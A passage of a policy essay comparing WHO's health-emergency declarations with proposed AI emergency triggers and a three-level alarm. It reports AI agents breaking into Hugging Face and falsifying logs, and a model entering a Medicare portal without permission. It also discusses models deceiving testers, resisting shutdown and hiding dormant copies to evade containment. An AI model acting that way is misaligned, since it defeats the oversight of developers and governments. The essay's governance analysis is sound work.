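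If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, OpenAI would have had five days from 20 July, until 25 July, to report it. California would have allowed until 4 August, but only if the attack met the state's narrow definition of a reportable incident. VOA reports that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, which might bring the attack under California's clause on deceiving the developer. The Medicare access, as OpenAI describes it, probably would not have met California's definition.

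The US-China channel did not exist in time for either incident, and it might not have carried a warning about them anyway. Chan's test of serious physical or economic harm would probably have excluded both. Triolo's test of unauthorised access would have included the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, though Beijing would have had little reason to expect a call about it. The same test would have excluded the Medicare access because the channel is only between the US and China, and does not help a third country such as Australia when one of their models enters its systems.

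Nobody had the job of deciding whether to declare an emergency in these incidents, so there is no decision delay to measure. Neither incident clearly warranted an international declaration. But someone should at least have been able to raise the question in July, when it was still unclear who controlled the agents or how far they had spread.

### Proposals for something more

Planning for a loss of control over an AI system is a young field, and nearly all the main work Gruetzemacher lists dates from 2025 and 2026. At RAND, an American research institute, Somani and colleagues emphasised readiness within organisations and coordination between them, while Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined how to begin. Their colleague Vermeer examined drastic technical ways to stop such a system worldwide, including shutting down the internet. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience,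 a British think tank, studied gaps in the UK government's arrangements.

Gruetzemacher's own framework matches the response to the severity of the incident:

- **Class 0** calls for closer monitoring, isolating the affected system and automatic kill switches.
- **Class 1** calls for shutting down networks, cutting off computing power and coordinating internationally.
- **Class 2** calls for shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and accepts catastrophic side effects in order to prevent something worse.

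The framework also separates accidents from cases where an AI system works against its operators. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. When a system is hostile, officials need to authorise each step separately and deliberately, because the system may adapt to it.

This is more specific about the response than anything in the IHR, which leaves most of the response to governments. But Gruetzemacher leaves out most of what an international alarm is for. The framework sets aside how to detect and verify an incident, so it applies only after someone has established that control is lost. It also leaves out geopolitics, although Gruetzemacher acknowledges that dealing with an AI system that has spread across borders would take "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

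Mengesha concentrates on coordination and borrows from three existing systems: standing contacts between the US government and the operators of critical infrastructure, the International Atomic Energy Agency's shared vocabulary for nuclear incidents, and the IHR, which Mengesha values for forcing countries to pass on warnings within fixed times. Those fixed times apply when a country notifies WHO, but the decision to declare an emergency has no deadline.

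The paper's main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans in advance, covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented servers, the cloud provider might plan to cut off the account at a certain point, while the developer's plan might rely on that account staying open so that its staff could study the copy. The authority would look for such conflicts before a crisis and test the plans in drills.

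Companies would need a reason to take part. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or government contracts. Companies would also have to post bonds, which they would lose if their own trigger was met and they did nothing. Mengesha expects resistance, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later, and a false alarm damages credibility and creates pressure to relax the standard.

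Part of the case for the registry comes from laboratory games about climate change, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapses when players don't know how much is enough, partly because each then doubts that the others will pay. A registry could reduce the doubt about what others will do. It would do much less to settle where the danger begins, which AI companies disagree about. It also wouldn't include a way to declare an emergency, so governments would still need some way to agree that one of the filed scenarios was happening.

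On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement that comes closer to this. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

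The statement creates no agency and names no thresholds. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, had not signed when it appeared, nor had Britain and France. Its trigger is a capability rather than an incident, so OpenAI's Critical designation might have led to a meeting, but the intrusions of June and July would not necessarily have done so. The leaders separately urged governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents.

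None of these proposals includes an equivalent of the PHEIC, though Jon Truby and the World Internet Conference cite parts of WHO's system as precedents.

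## Designing a trigger for an AI emergency

In November 2026 California's government and three members of the US House of Representatives separately proposed powers to stop a dangerous AI system by emergency order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. The House proposal, an outline called the SAFE AI Act, would cover models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Neither proposal is law or would create an international alarm. But anyone drafting such a power faces many of the choices that WHO's member states made in the International Health Regulations (IHR), and nearly twenty years of declarations offer some evidence about those choices.

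### What to measure

A trigger can depend on a model's capabilities, an incident, how far a system has spread, or whether anyone still controls it. The 2009 influenza dispute showed the danger of relying on geographic spread, the easiest thing to measure, but reliable figures on severity would have come too late. The definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) avoids this problem because it covers the risk of harm rather than the harm so far.

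AI companies' own thresholds mostly measure capability, and so would the trigger that the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed. Mengesha wants triggers that also use outside measures of AI's effect on society. Mengesha points out that AI harms lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. A trigger built from a list of hazards could therefore leave out the one that causes the emergency, as the 1969 health regulations did not cover SARS.

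It seems sensible to use different measures for different actions. A dangerous capability is a reason to prepare, since nothing has happened yet, and an intrusion is a reason to investigate. Loss of control is probably the best test for declaring an emergency, because a developer that still controls its system can usually stop it without help from governments. That decision can also consider severity, forecast from what the system can reach. An uncontrolled agent in a hospital's network could justify declaring an emergency on the first day, before any patient is harmed.

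### A fixed trigger or a judgement

Officials have hesitated both when the trigger was a judgement and when it was a written condition. Declaring a PHEIC is a judgement, and Directors-General took 138 and 350 days to declare one in two Ebola epidemics. Phase 6 had a written condition, but in 2009 WHO spent weeks deciding whether sustained community spread had begun outside the Americas.

Chatham House wants emergency powers to start automatically under specific conditions. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the California and SAFE AI Act triggers depend on judgements rather than measurements, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. The paper advises companies to write down observable signals for their own use, such as a model acting outside its test environment or showing unexpected autonomy in research work.

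Gruetzemacher would use both automatic circuit breakers for accidents and separately authorised steps against a hostile system. One reason to prefer this split is that a hostile system could learn a fixed rule and stay just inside it, whereas trading agents that accidentally drain a market aren't trying to evade the rule.

For an international alarm, a fixed condition could require the responsible official to make a decision, without dictating what it should be. Once an event met the condition, the official would have, say, 24 hours to declare an emergency or publish the reasons for not doing so. WHO's mpox committee did something similar in June 2022 when it listed developments that would prompt a new assessment. In June 2014, such a rule would have obliged Margaret Chan to answer her staff's proposal on Ebola instead of letting it sit for two months. She might still have refused, but she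 would have had to explain why publicly.

### Who declares and who advises

At WHO, one person decides whether to declare an emergency, and a committee advises. This arrangement worked quickly for Ebola in 2026 but badly for COVID-19 in January 2020, when Tedros waited for a consensus he did not need.

Nobody has the equivalent job for AI. A former chief of staff at the OECD asked several years ago who would be in charge if AI went wrong, and writes in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that the question remains unanswered after the Security Council's debate in September. US Senator Bernie Sanders tried to fill the gap himself by declaring AI a national emergency in early December, but only the president can do that (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). A declaration like his has no legal effect, and if many people make them, a real one may become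 harder to recognise.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) objects that voluntary policies let each AI company decide what counts as an emergency. Miotti proposes an international institution that would detect dangers, raise the alarm and halt development, and would also be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. Governments could adopt the alarm without the monopoly on development, which would be far harder to agree on.

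The advice could come from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Chatham House wants to give them a formal role in crises because they already have agreements with developers and carry out joint tests. The institutes would need protection from their own governments as well as from the companies. The American institute, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department and has been renamed twice, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026).

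Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told a state hearing that private auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's expert panel therefore suggested that state officials might assign the auditors.

The record of health emergency declarations supports giving the power to declare an AI emergency to one named official, with a deputy. The official could act before the advisers meet but would have to publish the advisers' view afterwards. The developer would supply evidence but have no vote. The IHR allow 48 hours for consulting an affected state, but consultation with an AI developer should probably last a few hours at most, since its objections can still be heard after the declaration takes effect.

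### One level or several

WHO's record provides little evidence on whether a middle level of alert makes governments act, because member states rejected the proposals for a level below the PHEIC. An additional level is easier to justify if it triggers a different action. Gruetzemacher's three classes of incident do this, since the measures they allow range from disrupting a single data centre to shutting down electricity.

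The threshold rule, which weighs the cost of a false alarm against the benefit of a true one, shows why measures this different should not share a trigger. The values here are invented:

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Benefit if it is true | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask developers for information | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Suspend one AI system | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Shut down networks in several countries | 100 | 150 | 40% |

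If a trigger has three levels, an official who is 15% sure of an emergency can get information and suspend the system while she finds out whether a shutdown is necessary. With a single level, she would have to order all of these measures or none.

### What should follow automatically

Europe's 2009 vaccine contracts are the clearest example of an automatic consequence going wrong. A PHEIC, by contrast, automatically triggers little more than non-binding advice, and most governments did almost nothing for a month after the COVID-19 declaration.

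Chatham House's list of contingency powers lies between these. Governments would be able to demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how a system operates, and open international channels, all subject to the courts. California's proposal is stronger because a shutdown order would take effect at once and the developer could challenge it afterwards. Officials would still have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, by Saxena, adds that the state would step in when the developer "cannot or will not" contain the danger. That condition would spare cooperative companies, but officials might lose hours establishing that a company was not cooperating.

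Keeping logs, answering questions from investigators, and warning other governments are the best candidates for automatic action because they impose little burden and are easy to undo. Suspending a system that a hospital or bank depends on is harder to undo, so a person should decide whether to do it. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the highest class of measures, because a false alarm could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. The exception would be a circuit breaker with an extreme threshold, for use if people had already lost the ability to carry out containment themselves.

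An order also has no effect if nobody can carry it out. Miotti proposes regular drills in which regulators measure how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from its users. WHO could send antiviral drugs to 72 countries in May 2009 because it had rehearsed the delivery. The measured times would also help officials set the trigger. If a drill showed that a shutdown took two days, officials would have to act on weaker evidence than if it took ten minutes.

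Governments can make an early alarm easier to justify by reducing the harm a mistake would do. Gruetzemacher makes this argument for backup power and for reserves of food and medicine. Officials will be more willing to order a network shutdown if the harm from it would be manageable.

### What to publish

WHO drew suspicion by keeping the names of its influenza advisers secret. The body running an AI alarm should avoid this by publishing its advisers' names and financial interests before it needs their advice, because many experts on advanced AI have worked for the companies that develop it or hold shares in them.

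Mengesha wants companies and governments to disclose both their triggers and their reasoning for acting on a signal. If a cloud provider knows that a regulator will wait for a second laboratory's opinion, it can decide whether to disconnect a customer in the meantime. The proposed registry would keep the scenarios broadly accessible but could restrict the detailed response plans to those who need them.

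The same split would suit declarations. The official could publish which conditions the event met, how likely she thought a severe outcome was, and what remained unknown. In the road-salting experiments, people made better decisions when they saw the probability as well as the advice. The official would withhold unrepaired security flaws and the exact settings of automatic monitors, because an attacker or a hostile AI system could use them.

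A published decision not to declare an emergency would need the same detail. After WHO repeatedly declined to declare one over the Ebola outbreak in Kivu, governments could not tell whether it thought the outbreak was too small or that a declaration would do too much harm.

### Lowering and ending the alarm

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, proposed that an AI emergency declared by the governor of an American state should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. These limits are stricter than the three-month limit on WHO's temporary recommendations.

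Gruetzemacher seems to advise the opposite for hostile systems, which is to keep each containment measure until investigators have verified that the threat is gone. A system could have hidden dormant copies of itself on thousands of ordinary devices, ready to restart when the news reported that restrictions were ending. If officials restored the networks too early, they would have to start containment again.

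Treating the emergency and the dangerous system separately could reconcile the two. The official's wider powers would expire on a fixed date unless she showed why she still needed them. The dangerous system would stay suspended under an ordinary court order until its developer showed that it was safe to restart, perhaps first in the restricted "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher suggests for diagnosis.

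California's plan would also require the state's emergency office to investigate after every shutdown order, identify lessons and update its guidance. That is a good rule, but it would cover only cases where officials acted. Two of the most instructive reviews of WHO's record examined decisions that officials had made late or not at all. An alarm system for AI emergencies should also have refusals to act reviewed by people who took no part in them.

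### Where the comparison with disease fails

**Growth and base rates.** Epidemiologists could estimate within weeks how fast the 2020 coronavirus was spreading and compare it with earlier outbreaks. Nobody has a doubling time for an out-of-control AI system, or a record of past emergencies that would show how often a given warning sign proves serious. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. His opinion is informed, but it isn't based on a record of earlier cases, as a tornado forecast is. The lack of such a record is a reason for more caution before taking burdensome measures, but not for delaying measures that impose little burden, which are the only way to begin building one.

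**Speed.** Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Suppose a system doubled its number of copies every six hours. A one-day delay would multiply the copies by 16, whereas it would add only about 10% to the cases in an outbreak that doubles weekly. WHO's fastest decision since 2009 took 12 days, and such a system would have run out of computers to copy itself to long before then. The six-hour figure is invented, and a system that needs rare hardware might spread slowly or not at all. But the possibility is a strong reason for an earlier trigger, with some automatic steps.

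A sick patient can turn up at any hospital, but the records of what an AI model did may exist only on its developer's servers. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. An outside official will therefore usually learn less, and later, than WHO's Director-General would about an outbreak. This is a reason to make companies report at a lower level of suspicion, and to accept information from victims, employees and rival companies, as the 2005 health regulations allowed WHO to use newspapers.

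**Systems that behave differently when tested.** Unlike a virus, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI models deceived people or resisted being shut down, and a model capable of this might pass a safety test and misbehave afterwards. In May 2026 a second negative test was enough for WHO to withdraw its report of Ebola in Kinshasa. A clean result from an AI model deserves less weight, so officials should be quicker to raise an alarm and slower to end one than they would be for a disease.

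An outbreak can begin in any country, but the most advanced AI systems come from a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China. An official could contact all of them in an afternoon and ask whether a rogue agent was theirs. A low-level alarm therefore takes less effort and is more useful than its medical counterpart, which favours an early trigger. This advantage would disappear once a capable system was running on thousands of private devices. And because so few countries are involved, one uncooperative government can undo most of the benefit.

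**Warnings that look like marketing.** WHO did not sell influenza vaccine, yet people accused it of helping the companies that did. An AI company has a more direct conflict of interest, because calling its own model dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and still went public valued at $1.5 trillion. Companies routinely list every conceivable risk when they sell shares, so this proves little about how seriously investors took the warning. But it suggests that a company's word alone would be a weak basis for declaring a public emergency. Independent experts should confirm a company's warning before officials use it to justify compulsory measures.

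Together, the differences between AI and public health emergencies favour an alarm that is raised earlier than WHO's and triggers less action at first. Speed and secrecy make waiting more dangerous, but the lack of any track record makes mistakes more likely, so the case for drastic early action is much weaker.

### A three-level trigger, tried on the events of 2026

Suppose a group of governments appoints a coordinator and adopts these rules. Nobody has proposed them in this form.

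- **Level 1, notice.** It starts automatically when a developer reports that a model has reached its highest danger level, or that it cannot rule this out. It also starts when an AI system enters a computer system without permission, even if it escaped from a test. Every large developer has 24 hours to say whether the system is its own, and must keep its logs. The notice lapses after 30 days.
- **Level 2, emergency.** The coordinator may declare it if an AI system could cause severe harm in more than one country and nobody has shown that it is under control. The developer must suspend the system and share its evidence with the participating governments. The emergency lapses after seven days unless the coordinator presents new evidence.
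- **Level 3, grave emergency.** The coordinator may declare it if the system keeps operating after attempts to stop it, and severe harm in several countries has begun or is imminent. Ministers meet within 12 hours to decide whether to shut down networks or data centres. It lapses after three days unless they renew it.

Applied to the year's two incidents and to OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, the rules give these results:

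| Event | Level | Date | Whose information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 1 | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| | 2, at the coordinator's discretion | From 17 July | Hugging Face, plus developers' failure to identify the agents |
| Entry to Australian Medicare portal | 1 | The day OpenAI found out, between June and 10 September | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra possibly "Critical" | 1 | 7 August | OpenAI |

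The date of 16 July assumes that Hugging Face could already tell that its intruder was an AI system. If it could not, the notice would have had to wait until 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. A notice on 16 July would have required OpenAI to answer by 17 July, three days before it recognised them. The deadline might have made OpenAI look sooner, though it could also have replied that it did not yet know.

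The coordinator could then have declared Level 2, though it would have been a close decision. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, so tampering there could have spread harm to many countries, and nobody had yet shown that the agents were under control. Because nobody knew who the developer was, the coordinator would have had no particular system to suspend and could have done little except warn similar platforms and press the companies to keep looking. Once OpenAI had identified the agents and shown that it had stopped them, she would have had to end the emergency.

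A false alarm at Level 1 would have made a few companies search their logs for a day. At Level 2, OpenAI could have lost a week of work with the suspended system, and the coordinator could have lost some credibility. Critics would probably have called the alarm false, since no catastrophe followed.

In the Medicare portal case, the notice would have depended entirely on OpenAI. The rules would have brought the warning forward by more than two months if the company knew of the access in June, but by almost no time if it found out only in September. OpenAI reported no sign that anyone's records had been exposed, so Level 2 would not have applied as long as the company could show that the model had stopped. If the notice had been mistaken, the Australian government would only have had to check the portal's records, which it would presumably have wanted to do anyway.

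**GPT-6 Astra.** The trigger's wording matters most in this case. A trigger that required a confirmed designation would have been met on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing the model. These rules also cover a danger that the developer cannot rule out, so they would have been met on 7 August, leaving outside experts almost four weeks to examine the evidence before release. Level 2 would not have followed, because OpenAI still controlled the model. If the experts had found the danger exaggerated, they would have lost their time and OpenAI would have gained some free publicity.

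None of these cases would have triggered Level 3. This suggests that false alarms would be rare, but it does not show whether Level 3 would start in time when needed. The rules also seem to fit these cases well partly because their author knew what had happened. A fairer test would be to give officials the information available on each date, in random order and mixed with invented incidents, and see whether they chose the same levels.

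### Objections

The Cato Institute worries that officials will use fear of AI to claim emergency powers before there is an emergency. Many American state laws define a disaster so broadly that a governor could declare one over AI, and the governor may then be able to suspend regulations or seize property. During COVID-19, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato argues that legislatures should set such limits in advance, starting with a trigger based on objective findings by a technical body independent of the company involved.

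Most of this is persuasive, and it fits the example above, where each level has an end date and a short list of consequences. But "objective" is a hard standard to apply to forecasts. Officials can verify that an agent entered a network without permission, but they would have to forecast whether it is about to cause a catastrophe, and independent experts may disagree about that in good faith, as WHO's did in January 2020. Cato would not let a laboratory's internal warning justify emergency powers on its own. That limit is reasonable for Level 2, but it would work poorly for Level 1 because the internal warning may be the first that anyone outside the company hears of the danger. Cato accepts that a governor should be able to respond in the first hours.

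Another objection is that governments will not agree to any of this until after a disaster. Chatham House argues that lasting international rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become more politically damaging than cooperating. The history of the IHR partly supports this, since member states finished the 2005 revision only after SARS pushed them to.

The same history shows why a draft should be ready before a crisis. Chatham House gives the example of a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full American draft had been ready for years when governments wanted it. A crisis alone also does not guarantee reform. Even after COVID-19, governments rejected most of the deadlines that would have sped up WHO's emergency declarations.

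In their IPS Journal article *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) want governments to begin building an international AI agency now. They recall that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That speed is encouraging, but it is another case of governments waiting for the crisis. Safety institutes in allied countries could make a more modest start by adopting a common Level 1 notice. This would need little new law and would produce a record of true and false alarms, which nobody has today.

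The hardest objection to answer is that the major powers will ignore the alarm. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained in July that most countries have had no say in decisions about it, according to AFP's *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). An alarm run by countries without large AI companies could not suspend a system in California or Shenzhen.

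A declaration without American or Chinese support would still have some use. Hospitals, banks and network operators in the participating countries could disconnect from a suspect system, much as Uganda could trace contacts whatever happened across the border. If California's legislature adopts the governor's proposals, the state could also issue orders to several of the largest developers even if the federal government did nothing. But the coordinator should expect less benefit from a declaration without that support, so under the threshold rule she should declare less readily. Level 1 would lose the least value, because its main purpose is to spread information.

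Finally, companies may game the thresholds. A developer could stop testing just before a model reached the highest danger level, describe an intrusion as a software fault, or avoid writing that it "cannot rule out" a danger. In 2014 Guinea reported only its confirmed Ebola cases, which made the epidemic look smaller without any false statement.

A trigger for an AI emergency should rely partly on information that the developer doesn't control. Chatham House suggests that third parties could watch the public behaviour of AI systems for unusual patterns, as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm's books. California's panel wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

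Penalties need more care, because fining a company for an incident that hurt nobody would give it a reason to keep quiet, just as governments had a reason to hide outbreaks when reporting them hurt their trade. According to Bureau of AI, a revised federal bill called the FRONTIER ACT would add civil penalties for near misses. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, so the company's lawyers will be thinking about what a prompt report might reveal. The health record suggests punishing concealment heavily and honestly reported near misses lightly or not at all. Companies would remain liable for damage they caused, and some would still hide incidents and hope not to be caught, but they would no longer lose by reporting an incident that nobody else had noticed.
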